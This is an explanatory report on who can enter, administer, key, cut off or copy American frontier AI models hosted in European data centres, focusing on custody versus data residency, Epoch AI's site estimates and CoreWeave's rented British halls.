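# Who controls access to American frontier AI hosted in Europe outside the Stargate projects

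## Who can reach a model stored in a data centre

American AI developers run their models in data centres on several continents, including Europe, often in buildings owned by other companies. Frontier models, the most capable current models, are expensive to train. Their developers, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, charge customers to use them but keep the models themselves secret. European customers send these models confidential documents. Developers and customers therefore both have reason to care who controls access at the data centre, because someone there may be able to copy the model, read what customers send to it or turn it off. That person may not work for the company whose name is on the product.

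OpenAI's Stargate programme of large data centres supplied the best-known European plans, but OpenAI put the British part on hold in spring 2026. *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (Techzine, 2026) reports that OpenAI also gave up buying capacity directly at Narvik in Norway and will rent it through Microsoft instead. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that the contractor there plans to finish three buildings in 2027. Outside Stargate, the arrangements vary considerably between buildings.

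### What is in the building

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions can use them to turn a user's text into a useful reply. After training, they do not change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights, and *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the file size as 805 gigabytes. The model is open-weight, meaning that anybody may download the file, so a host who copies it takes nothing secret. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. The research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models' weights in the range of terabytes.

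Weights are worth stealing because they are the product of training, the expensive part of building a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both older models. To run a stolen copy, someone needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers in the weights fit together. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an expert might infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring would not apply to the copy.

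Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it requires the model's weights to be in the machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the hardware must have the weights in readable form because it computes on their actual values. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but in 2025 they were still far too slow for models of this size.

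Zhu and colleagues note that a new service cannot start answering until all the model's weights are in memory, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only a fraction of them for any one token. In their set-up, the model was split across four chips in one machine, each holding about 217 gigabytes, so the machine held a full copy. Operators start more copies when demand rises, and the team's software copied the weights from the first machine to eight others in about a third of a second. The weights then stay in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs, as *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out. During training, the weights change constantly and stay inside a few closely guarded clusters, whereas inference spreads finished, unchanging copies over many machines in different places, a lot of which are rented machines.

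A European data centre that runs an American model stores at least one complete copy of the model's weights, and a busy one stores many. RAND counted the size of the weights as an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice. That advantage is limited, since 805 gigabytes can cross a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about eleven minutes at full speed.

### Copying the model and reading the prompts

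Theft of weights and theft of customer data are separate problems, though both can happen on the same machine. Prompts, the messages customers send to the model, are small, differ every time and may be gone from memory within seconds. An intruder who reads them harms the customers who sent them, and has to keep listening to learn more. The weights are large and identical in every copy, so an intruder needs to take them only once, and nobody can recall the stolen copy. The theft harms the developer first, and perhaps the public if the model has dangerous abilities.

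According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an inference service may protect users' prompts without protecting the model, or the reverse, and each protection needs its own design. Good evidence that nobody at the host can read a hospital's prompts is therefore weak evidence that the host cannot copy the model, and vice versa.

Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is one of the 38 routes to a model that RAND catalogued. It requires an account but no access to the building, so the choice of host makes little difference.

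### The companies at a site

In October 2023 OpenAI could still say that it shared the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only with Microsoft, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Everyone else used the models over the network. By 2026 Jain and colleagues could describe it as normal for developers to rely on rented hardware, keeping control of the software but giving up physical control of the machines.

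Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify the model owner, the data owner and the service provider as the three parties to a request. Cohere, a Canadian developer, divides the provider's side further. According to its *Security Model*, the infrastructure provider can read anything in a machine's memory unless the machine uses confidential computing, hardware that isolates data during use. Neither list includes the company that owns the building. For a physical site, it helps to distinguish six roles.

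The landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and usually the guards. The operator runs the computers and sells their use. If the operator only rents space for its own computers, the arrangement is called colocation. The tenant is the operator's customer and keeps its software and data on those computers. It may be the model developer or a cloud company that resells the developer's model. The model developer made the weights and normally owns them. The chip supplier sells the processors and much of the low-level software they need, and rarely has staff on the premises. The end customer sends prompts and gets replies, and ordinarily has no other access.

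One company can fill several of these roles, and in practice they combine in roughly three ways. Google comes close to doing everything itself at Waltham Cross, north of London, where it runs its own cloud in its own data centre. CoreWeave, an American operator that rents out AI chips, uses space in other companies' data centres, with Digital Realty as its landlord at Crawley and Global Switch in London's Docklands. In Munich, a national operator, Deutsche Telekom, runs foreign technology, Nvidia's chips. European-run clouds that offer closed American models follow the Munich pattern, except that the model is foreign too.

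### Five questions

The same five questions apply to all of these sites:

1. Who can enter the hall?
2. Who administers the machines?
3. Who holds the keys?
4. Who can grant or stop use?
5. Whom can a court or government order to do any of these things?

Entry matters because some of the routes in RAND's catalogue, such as plugging a device into a server or bribing a technician, require someone in the room. But being in the room does not give a person a login. Administration is the power to log in, install software and manage the machines remotely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even a cloud company whose staff cannot log in to a customer's machine typically retains a "control plane", a set of management tools that lets them shut the machine down, duplicate it or change its security settings.

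The keys are encryption keys. A developer can encrypt the stored weights and release the key only to machines it trusts, which lets it decide where the model may start. The two parts of the fourth question often have different answers, because many people can stop a service, including whoever controls the electricity, but few can open an account. The legal question comes last because a company can obey an order only as far as its powers allow, and the other four questions identify those powers.

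A dispute in November 2025 concerned the difference between having permission to access a model's weights and being able to get at them. Anthropic had committed to protecting Claude's weights against corporate espionage teams, among others. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka objected that Claude runs in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where an executive could send people to the machines. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company's protections cover cloud environments like any others, and declined to discuss particular partners. A colleague of his said that the policy left Habryka's scenario out of scope, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka agreed that almost none did, but argued that the relevant number was how many people could reach the machines,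 which he estimated at two or three thousand on Anthropic's reading of "insider".

Neither side published access records, so these are guesses, and Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year. But Habryka also doubted that Anthropic could see the hosts' cameras or any tamper-proof log of who approached the machines. If that is right, Anthropic has to take the host's word about who entered, however well it guards its keys.

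### An invented case

Suppose that a Californian developer, Larkspur, has a closed model running near Antwerp. Scheldehal owns the building and employs the guards, so it decides who enters. A Dutch cloud company, Noordrek, rents a hall there, and its engineers administer the machines. Larkspur stores the weights as an encrypted file and keeps the key on its own servers in California, which release it each time a machine in Antwerp starts the model. Cadran, a French software firm, sells the service to hospitals and opens and closes their accounts. Noordrek belongs to Tidewell, a group in Virginia. Tidewell touches nothing at the site, but an American court could order it to make its subsidiary act. (The other four companies are subject to some court as well.)

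Suppose someone wants to cut off a hospital in Ghent. Cadran can do it in a minute by closing the hospital's account. Larkspur cannot cut off just one hospital. It can withhold the key, but the machines already have the weights in memory and will keep running the model until someone restarts them. Noordrek can shut the machines down for every customer at once. Scheldehal can do the same by cutting the power, even though its staff cannot read anything stored on them.

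The ranking changes if the aim is to copy the model. Cadran, which had the most precise control over the hospital, cannot reach the weights, but a Noordrek engineer may well be able to. Ownership does not predict the outcome in either case. Scheldehal owns the building, Noordrek owns the machines, Larkspur owns the weights, and Tidewell owns Noordrek.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value, which is good evidence that a data centre's location is a poor guide to who runs it. The figures are weaker evidence of who could reach a model inside, because the paper found no operator for 53% of the projects and counts as operators both companies that run the facility and companies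 that provide the cloud. Equinix, which mainly rents out space, is therefore listed alongside Amazon's cloud division.

### Custody is not data residency

Custody of the weights means the practical ability to copy, move, withhold or delete them, whoever owns them. In the Antwerp case, Larkspur and Noordrek share custody, whether or not a contract uses the word. Providers much more often promise data residency, which instead concerns where they store a customer's data and sometimes also where they process it.

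Data sovereignty and cloud sovereignty are easy to confuse. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) repeats a distinction from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI: data sovereignty concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, while cloud sovereignty concerns hosting location and control of access. Custody of a model is a matter of control of access. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) likewise treats sovereignty as operational control, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. According to *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), judging by where data are stored can overstate a country's control.

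A German firm's contract might guarantee that its conversations are stored in Frankfurt. The provider could honour that and still send each prompt to Virginia for an answer, so the model's weights need not be in Europe. If the contract also guarantees processing in Germany, a full copy of the weights has to be in Germany while the model answers. The firm still wouldn't know who in the data centre could copy the model or switch it off.

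### The sites and their dates

CoreWeave's halls are the oldest of the sites compared here. Data Center Dynamics reported that the one at Crawley, south of London, went live in October 2024 and the one in Docklands in December. Google opened Waltham Cross in September 2025, and the Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia cloud in Munich followed in February 2026. The European-run clouds are services that may draw on several buildings, so they have no single opening date.

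Loughton in Essex, where Nscale planned its first British data centre, is not among them. Microsoft has pulled out of a deal to be the main customer there, according to a Telegraph report cited in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). The authorities have told Nscale to expect no power supply until the 2030s.

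## How to tell whether an American frontier model runs at a site

Who holds a model's weights matters only if those weights are secret. A European data hall full of Nvidia chips may be running a closed American model, an open-weight model or a car maker's crash simulations. Outsiders can seldom look inside, so they have to rely on what companies publish and on satellite images.

### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

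The best evidence is a statement by the developer or the operator that a particular model runs at a particular site, because both companies know whether it does. A statement that a model "will run" there describes only a plan. If OpenAI says only that it uses a building, it may be answering customers there, training a new model or running experiments.

The next best evidence is a contract for a named site. In August 2026 Tydal Data Center, in central Norway, announced a deal worth 55 billion kroner over 16 years to supply computing power to a "leading American AI laboratory". According to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026), Tydal's owner, Bitdeer, signed with Volta Infrastructure. The laboratory is Volta's customer, and Dell supplies the equipment. Tydal's chairman, Haakon Bryhni, said that the agreement forbids him to name the laboratory, but that it would sell AI services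 to Europe, which suggests the site will be used for inference. A deal this large is good evidence that an American developer's models will run at Tydal, but we can't tell from it which developer's. It is also not evidence that any run there yet, since Bitdeer planned to open the first phase only at the end of 2026.

Other contracts identify the developer, but it is easy to mistake which site will supply the computing power. Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to pay Nscale, a British company with sites in Norway, $45 billion for computing power. The capacity will come from West Virginia, as Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *Bloomberg: Aker-selskap inngikk stor datasenterkontrakt med Anthropic* (2026).

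Service documents are good evidence of which country a model runs in, but not of which building. If a provider guarantees that processing, and not just storage, happens in Germany, a copy of the model must be in the country. If the provider has only one suitable data centre there, the copy is almost certainly in it. If the provider has several, or rents space from other companies, the copy could be at any of those sites.

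Satellite images and power estimates can show that a building is finished, that it is probably running and roughly how many chips it contains, but not whose software is on the chips. Launch announcements are even weaker evidence, because companies often write them before the building exists and use phrases such as "leading AI models", which could mean open-weight models as well as closed ones.

### Why size settles so little

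A site's size says little about whether a frontier model runs there, because almost any AI data centre is big enough for inference. For example, a model with one trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight. (The one trillion figure is only illustrative, because the developers of closed frontier models do not publish how large the models are.) A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the whole model with 128 gigabytes to spare. A server with eight of the newer B200 chips has about 1,440 gigabytes, which leaves about 440.

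At 16 bits per weight, the model grows to 2,000 gigabytes and needs two servers of either type. Developers can also use fewer bits, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose 805-gigabyte file works out to about 4 bits per weight.

CoreWeave's halls at Crawley and in Docklands use H200 chips, according to Lightwave's *CoreWeave's initial UK data centers are now operational* (2025), so a single server in either hall could hold the trillion-weight model at 8 bits. This is a reason not to dismiss small sites, but it isn't evidence that either hall hosts a frontier model.

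Serving many people takes much more hardware. The server keeps intermediate results in memory for each open conversation so that it does not have to reprocess the earlier text for every new word. If this takes 2 gigabytes per conversation, the H200 server has space for 64 conversations at once, and a service with 100,000 open conversations needs more than 1,500 such servers. The actual amount of memory varies widely with the model's design and the length of the text.

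Training a model takes more memory than running it. A common method stores each weight together with its latest correction, running averages of past corrections and a more precise copy of the weight, which takes about 16 bytes per weight. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need 16,000 gigabytes, or fifteen H200 servers. But time is the tighter limit. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, so ten trillion tokens would require 6 × 10²⁵ operations. One B200 server has a peak speed of about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 8 bits. At 40% of that speed, it would need roughly 120 years. A site that is too small to train a frontier model is still almost always large enough to run one.

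### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates for 96 of the world's largest AI data centres, ranging from under 50 to over 1,000 megawatts. Its researchers find sites through news, company announcements and other databases, then study satellite images, permits and company documents.

Cooling equipment is the most useful thing in the images, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas lead from there to the chips:

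- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the electricity available to servers, network and storage, excluding cooling. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, the researchers infer it from what the chips' owner was buying about three months earlier. They then convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would have the same peak speed at 8 bits.

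The power estimates are easily accurate enough to tell a 40-megawatt site from a 400-megawatt one. A unit's true cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate, but where the researchers had another figure to compare with, their model gave between 77% and 118% of it. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Outsiders would find it harder to repeat the work starting from the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not detail how to analyse them.

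The cooling method fails when several companies share a building. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, gives the example of an xAI cluster in Atlanta. xAI occupies only part of the building, so Epoch AI did not attribute the building's cooling to xAI and instead took the number of chips from documents submitted to a local development authority. The same problem could affect attempts to measure CoreWeave's rented halls in Britain from above.

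Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal the user, because AI developers and cloud companies often keep their arrangements secret. In its database, Epoch AI calls whoever owns the chips the "owner" and an AI developer that uses them a "user". The researchers list a user for 71 of the 96 sites and mark each name as confident, likely or speculative.

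### OpenAI at Øvrebø

Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) lists OpenAI as the speculative user of the data centre at Øvrebø in southern Norway. It puts the site at 42 megawatts and about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

Globaia's copy of the data gives 20,096 B200 chips, so the estimate works out to about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. Epoch AI's total for the site implies that each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is about 2.53 times the speed of an H100, so the site's chips are equivalent to roughly 51,000 H100s.

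It is less certain that all of this belongs to CoreWeave. The landlord, Bulk Infrastructure, had started building a 42-megawatt facility by January 2024. In March 2025, Bulk Infrastructure's *CoreWeave partners with Bulk* (2025) announced that the two companies would have a large cluster of Nvidia chips running by that summer. A satellite image from July 2025 showed a building that appeared to be in operation. Because the dates matched, Epoch AI's researchers assumed that CoreWeave leased the whole building. The announcement doesn't give the cluster's size, so if CoreWeave took only half the building, the true figure would be nearer 25,000 H100-equivalents.

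There is even less evidence linking OpenAI to the site. Epoch AI lists three sources for the site: the partnership announcement, Bulk's announcement of its expansion and a brochure for the campus. The companies name none of CoreWeave's customers in the partnership announcement. Epoch AI also doesn't mention OpenAI in its dated notes on the site, which explain the power and the lease.

The labels at CoreWeave's American sites suggest why OpenAI was named. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* and *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) also list OpenAI as the speculative user. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) lists it as the likely user, but there the sources include a Wall Street Journal report of plans to rent to OpenAI. The researchers probably reasoned that OpenAI rents a lot of computing power from CoreWeave and so may well be using any given CoreWeave site. That guess is sensible, but it is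 based on CoreWeave's business in general and would apply almost as well to a hall in Crawley.

The warning is also easy to miss. The satellite-image view of Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* lists the user as "OpenAI" with no marker, so someone who copied the name from there would present a guess as a fact. Epoch AI does revise such labels. On 30 October 2026 it changed the chip owner at one Chinese site from VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)", according to its *AI data centers updates*.

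### Nvidia's British "AI factories"

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, Nvidia (2025) announced up to £11 billion of investment in British data centres with up to 120,000 of its chips. It promised that its partners would build and operate "AI factories" by the end of 2026 to serve "leading AI models, including those from OpenAI", and named CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nscale as partners. The announcement could be misread to mean that OpenAI's models would run at all three companies' sites.

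Later in the release, Nvidia named only one model, GPT-5, and only in connection with Stargate UK, which was to use Nscale's data centres. It said only that OpenAI was "expected" to use the chips for GPT-5. Nscale and Microsoft were to build a supercomputer at Loughton with more than 24,000 chips for Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Nvidia did not mention which models it would run. Nvidia also named no model for the data centre that CoreWeave was to open in Scotland for "researchers and businesses". The release ends with the usual legal warning that such expectations may not come true.

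Most of the sites had not run an American frontier model by early December 2026. McCallion reports in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* that OpenAI blamed regulation and energy prices when it paused Stargate UK on 9 April. There were already doubts about the project. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement, and that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard on the supercomputer's planned site. Loughton is still waiting for power, and Dina reports that Nscale is looking for sources other than the grid.

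The Scottish project is further along. CoreWeave's landlord there is DataVita, and CoreWeave has taken the entire capacity of two data centres for 15 years, according to the Scottish National Investment Bank, one of the lenders. In August 2026 DataVita's managing director said that the first would be complete within the year (Oladimeji, 2026, *DataVita Secures £300m Debt Facility for North Lanarkshire Data Center Expansion*). That would meet Nvidia's deadline for a building, but it would not mean that an OpenAI model runs there. In early December there was no public sign that any of the three projects was serving an OpenAI model.

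McCallion cites a Bloomberg report that Google will rent the London capacity that OpenAI left open. If it does, the user will change from one American frontier developer to another while the operator stays the same.

### A four-step scale

For any site and date, the evidence that a closed American frontier model is running there falls into one of four grades:

1. Confirmed: the developer or operator has stated that a named closed frontier model runs at the site.
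2. Probable: nobody has said so outright, but evidence about this particular site points to such a model. Examples are a reported rental to a frontier developer in a building that is now running, or a guarantee of processing in a country where the provider has only one suitable data centre.
3. Possible: the site is running suitable chips, but the link to a frontier developer comes from the operator's business elsewhere, a speculative estimate or a vague announcement.
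4. No evidence: the site is not yet running, or nothing public connects it with a closed frontier model. Having enough memory does not raise the grade.

On this scale, Denton is "probable" and Øvrebø is "possible". The three British projects in Nvidia's announcement rate as "no evidence", as does Tydal until its first phase opens. A site with that grade may still run a frontier model, because a developer can forbid its host to mention it, as Tydal's customer did. When the first phase opens, Tydal will move up to "probable" even if the laboratory stays anonymous, because the contract covers that site and involves an American developer. It will be "confirmed" only if the laboratory or Volta says which model is there.

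## CoreWeave's rented data halls in Britain

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. By the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, it operated 43 data centres in leased or licensed space, with more than 850 megawatts of power in use. In Britain it has a different landlord at each location.

| Location | Landlord | Nvidia chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawley | Digital Realty | H200 | Running since October 2024 |
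| London Docklands | Global Switch | H200 | Running since December 2024 |
| North Lanarkshire, Scotland | DataVita | GB300 | First of two buildings due in 2026 |
| "Sovereign" deployment | Not announced | GB300 and RTX PRO | Planned |

### The sites and the money

Digital Realty has two buildings on the Manor Royal industrial estate in Crawley. Data Center Dynamics gives their combined capacity as 24 megawatts but does not say which of them CoreWeave uses. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the whole campus could power about 2,400 servers, or 19,000 chips, if CoreWeave were the only customer. That would be enough for about 150,000 simultaneous conversations with the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. The real numbers are probably lower, because Digital Realty rents space to many companies.

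Global Switch also has two buildings in Docklands and plans a third. When CoreWeave announced the English halls, it said they use Nvidia's Quantum-2 InfiniBand, a fast network that joins many servers into one cluster. Such a network suits training, but a cluster built for training can also run inference, and CoreWeave advertises that customers can switch between the two. The equipment is therefore weak evidence of whether the halls are used for training or inference.

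The Scottish halls will have newer Nvidia chips, called Grace Blackwell Ultra or GB300. Each has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four of them, rather than eight, could hold the trillion-weight model at 8 bits. DataVita's announced lease with CoreWeave covers only two data centres, DV1, which DataVita is expanding, and DV3, which it is building. DataVita also applied in September 2026 to build DV4, according to Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall*.

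The British state bears part of the financial risk in Scotland. According to the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026), the fund has guaranteed £202 million, or 80% of the loans from three commercial banks. The Scottish National Investment Bank has committed another £35 million without a guarantee.

DataVita, a Scottish company, will provide the buildings, but the American company CoreWeave has leased all the capacity and will run the computers. The National Wealth Fund presents the project as strengthening Britain's "sovereign AI capability", and DataVita's managing director said that the country needs AI "built here and run here". The fund mentions no right for the government to use the chips, choose the tenants or inspect the halls. The guarantee gives the government a financial interest in DataVita repaying its loans, but no say in who uses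 the computers.

CoreWeave pledged £1 billion in May 2024, £750 million that October and £1.5 billion in September 2025. These pledges add up to £3.25 billion, but CoreWeave put the total at £2.5 billion, as reported in DC Post MEA's *CoreWeave Announces £1.5bn UK AI data center investment*. The figures are consistent only if the £750 million was part of one of the other two pledges. The pledges cover capacity and operations across several sites, so they don't show the size of any one hall.

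The September 2025 announcement also included plans for a further "sovereign AI infrastructure deployment". CoreWeave gave no location, landlord, customer or opening date, and did not explain what would make it sovereign. The word could mean a government customer, British staff or just a British address. The project includes RTX PRO chips, which have 96 gigabytes of memory each, so even eight of them could not hold the trillion-weight model. They suit smaller models and graphics, which is a small clue that the customers might be a mixture of public bodies and companies. But the project also includes GB300 chips, which could run almost anything.

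### The building and the cabinet

CoreWeave warns investors in its annual report that, because it leases its space, "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities". On its security page, it tells customers that only its authorised "employees and personnel" can touch its infrastructure. The first statement is about the buildings, and the second is about CoreWeave's own equipment, which it keeps in locked cabinets inside them. Digital Realty could therefore control every outside door at Crawley even if none of its staff had a key to a cabinet.

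CoreWeave's warning to investors probably makes its position sound weaker than it is from day to day, because companies list almost everything that could go wrong in their annual reports, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Its security page is meant to win customers, and the promise it makes to them describes a rule that somebody could break. The word "personnel" may also cover contractors.

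In colocation, the company renting the space (here, CoreWeave) normally gives the landlord a list of people who may enter it, and the landlord's guards check arrivals against the list. CoreWeave requires a work-related reason and a manager's approval for each person's access. CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance* adds that visitors must show photo identification, pass a background check and stay with an escort. Cameras cover every cage, aisle and door, and a digital log records who uses the doors.

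CoreWeave does not say there whose employees provide the escort, watch the cameras or keep the log. If the landlord's employees do, a developer with model weights at Crawley would have to trust CoreWeave's records, and CoreWeave would have to trust the landlord's.

CoreWeave requires its landlords to follow SOC 2 and ISO 27001 throughout their contracts. Under SOC 2, an outside auditor reports on a company's security controls, while ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both make it more likely that a landlord checks identities and keeps proper logs, but a developer could not learn from either one who had been near its servers on a given day. CoreWeave acknowledges in its annual report that it reviews its landlords' security measures but cannot ensure that they would be sufficient against a cyberattack.

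The landlord has the most control through the electricity supply. CoreWeave says that in some leased buildings it does not control the generators and fuel tanks, so after a power cut it could depend on the landlord to restore power. Cooling is almost as important, because densely packed AI servers soon overheat and shut down without it. CoreWeave also warns that a landlord could end its contract, close the building or go bankrupt.

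None of this would give the landlord a copy of a model, and cutting the power erases the weights from the chips' memory. A landlord's employee who got into a cabinet could remove a disk, but the disk would be useful only if its files were unencrypted or the thief could also get the key. A guard or cooling engineer involved in a theft would most plausibly let a stranger in or leave a door open. CoreWeave lists break-ins and wrongdoing by employees or contractors among the threats to its sites.

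CoreWeave may be the only company with computers at its Scottish sites, unlike at its English ones. If it has leased the full capacity of DV1 and DV3, fewer strangers will have a reason to enter, though DataVita's guards and engineers will still be there.

Renting the halls doesn't change CoreWeave's obligations to its customers. Its shared-responsibility terms, which divide security duties between CoreWeave and the customer, make CoreWeave responsible for keeping its data centres secure and powered. If the Crawley site lost power, the customer would complain to CoreWeave, which might then have to call Digital Realty.

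### One customer in each zone

*EU-WEST*, a page of CoreWeave's technical documentation, lists one cloud zone at Crawley and one in London. CoreWeave labels both "Dedicated Access" and says it reserves them for select customers. The page lists no Scottish zone, which fits with the Scottish halls not being open.

In an ordinary General Access zone, any customer can rent servers if there is space. Customers share a network, and CoreWeave uses special network processors to keep their traffic apart. A Dedicated Access zone is single-tenant, which CoreWeave defines to mean that no other customer runs work in the zone or shares its network equipment.

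In a shared zone, an attacker could open an account, rent a server and look for a flaw in the barriers between customers. A single-tenant zone has only one customer, so the attacker can't rent a server there and a flaw in those barriers matters much less. That is a good reason for a developer worried about the security of its weights to pay for a whole zone.

But CoreWeave says in the same definition that it manages these single-tenant zones, so its engineers and management systems have the same role there as anywhere else. The landlord's position doesn't change either. Other companies may rent space elsewhere in the building, since the promise covers only CoreWeave's own customers.

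If CoreWeave applies the definition of "single-tenant" strictly, each English hall has exactly one tenant, and the two halls together have one or two. But in launch statements quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Global Switch's chief executive spoke of the Docklands hall serving CoreWeave's "customers", in the plural. He may have been speaking loosely, or CoreWeave may have changed how it uses the hall since then. The tenant may also be a cloud company with thousands of customers of its own, because "single-tenant" refers only to who has the contract with CoreWeave, not to how many people's prompts pass through the hall.

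### What CoreWeave runs on each server

The documents on CoreWeave's managed service give a fairly detailed picture of the operator's powers. The service uses Kubernetes, widely used software that decides which program runs on which server. Assuming that the tenant at Crawley uses this service, a server there would start up roughly as follows:

1. A separate network processor helps the server to fetch its starting software over the network.
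2. The server loads an operating system and hardware drivers that CoreWeave maintains, along with security software.
3. Kubernetes, which CoreWeave also manages, assigns the server a program chosen by the tenant.
4. The tenant's program fetches the weights and loads them into the chips' memory.

The weights arrive only at the last step, when CoreWeave has already supplied nearly everything underneath them.

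CoreWeave's servers are "bare-metal", meaning they have no hypervisor, the software layer that lets several customers share one machine. In an ordinary cloud, whoever controls the hypervisor can usually read the memory of every customer on the machine. CoreWeave leaves it out mainly to make the servers faster, but this also removes one place from which an operator could read the weights.

Running without a hypervisor protects a customer well against other tenants, but the English halls have none. It offers only weak protection against CoreWeave, which is still responsible for the operating system. Anyone with full administrator rights on that system can normally read the memory of the programs running on it, unless the hardware prevents this. CoreWeave may limit these rights to a few engineers, or require a colleague's approval to use them, but it does not give those details in its descriptions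 of the system.

The network processor is Nvidia's BlueField-3, a small computer inside each server that runs its own Linux operating system independently of the server's main one. CoreWeave uses it to route traffic and enforce firewall rules. The separation helps the tenant because an intruder who takes over the server still cannot switch off the firewall. It also helps CoreWeave keep control, because whoever manages these processors can cut a server off from the network without logging in to it. They could also let out traffic that the tenant would want to block, although they could not read it if the tenant had encrypted it.

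CoreWeave manages these processors from a separate network zone, which also contains the Kubernetes management software. An attacker could break into that zone remotely, and would then be in a much better position than someone who broke into the building in Sussex.

CoreWeave also installs CrowdStrike's software by default on its managed clusters. CrowdStrike is an American security company whose software watches computers for signs of attack. Such software generally needs extensive rights on a machine, so CrowdStrike could also disrupt the service. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A large tenant may be able to negotiate a different arrangement.

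CoreWeave's shared-responsibility terms match this technical picture. CoreWeave is responsible for the physical site, the network, the servers and the Kubernetes platform. The customer is responsible for its own programs, data, encryption, backups and user permissions, so a developer that left its weights unencrypted in CoreWeave's storage would have neglected its own responsibility. CoreWeave has announced a service that lets customers keep their encryption keys elsewhere, but it was due to reach only limited availability in the last quarter of 2026.

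The clearest statement about staff access is in *Security & Compliance*, where CoreWeave says that its employees have signed non-disclosure agreements and can reach customer data only "as needed for critical operations". This confirms that some employees can reach customer data. CoreWeave does not define "critical operations" there, or promise to ask the customer first or tell them afterwards. Model weights are presumably customer data, so the clause would cover them too. The page is undated, and a contract with a large tenant could well be stricter.

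CoreWeave says that its management software, Mission Control, keeps an audit history and can send activity records to the customer's own security systems. The customer could use these records to spot an unexpected login or data transfer. But CoreWeave runs the software that produces them, so they are better evidence against a careless or dishonest engineer than against the company itself.

The records matter because a copy could leave very quickly. CoreWeave connects its regions with private fibre-optic lines that carry at least 400 gigabits per second. At full speed, a file the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would take about 16 seconds. Transfers between regions are free, and customers who work in several places routinely make large ones, so a theft might not stand out unless somebody has limited what may leave the hall.

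It is less clear where the people with these powers work. CoreWeave had 2,189 employees at the end of 2025, of whom only 222 worked outside the United States, across 19 countries. Those 222 presumably include sales and office staff at the European headquarters in London. With so few people abroad, CoreWeave probably administers its British servers partly from the United States and may rely on contractors for some on-site work.

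### Who the tenants are

CoreWeave has not publicly named the tenants of its English halls, so any guess must rely on its overall customer base. Microsoft accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, or about $3.4 billion of $5.1 billion. By the end of September 2025, OpenAI had agreed to spend up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave over several years, and Meta up to $14.2 billion.

Microsoft could provide two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue without renting any servers in Britain, because the whole Crawley campus has less than 3% of the power that CoreWeave was using at the end of 2025. Microsoft's share of revenue therefore doesn't imply a 67% chance that it is at Crawley.

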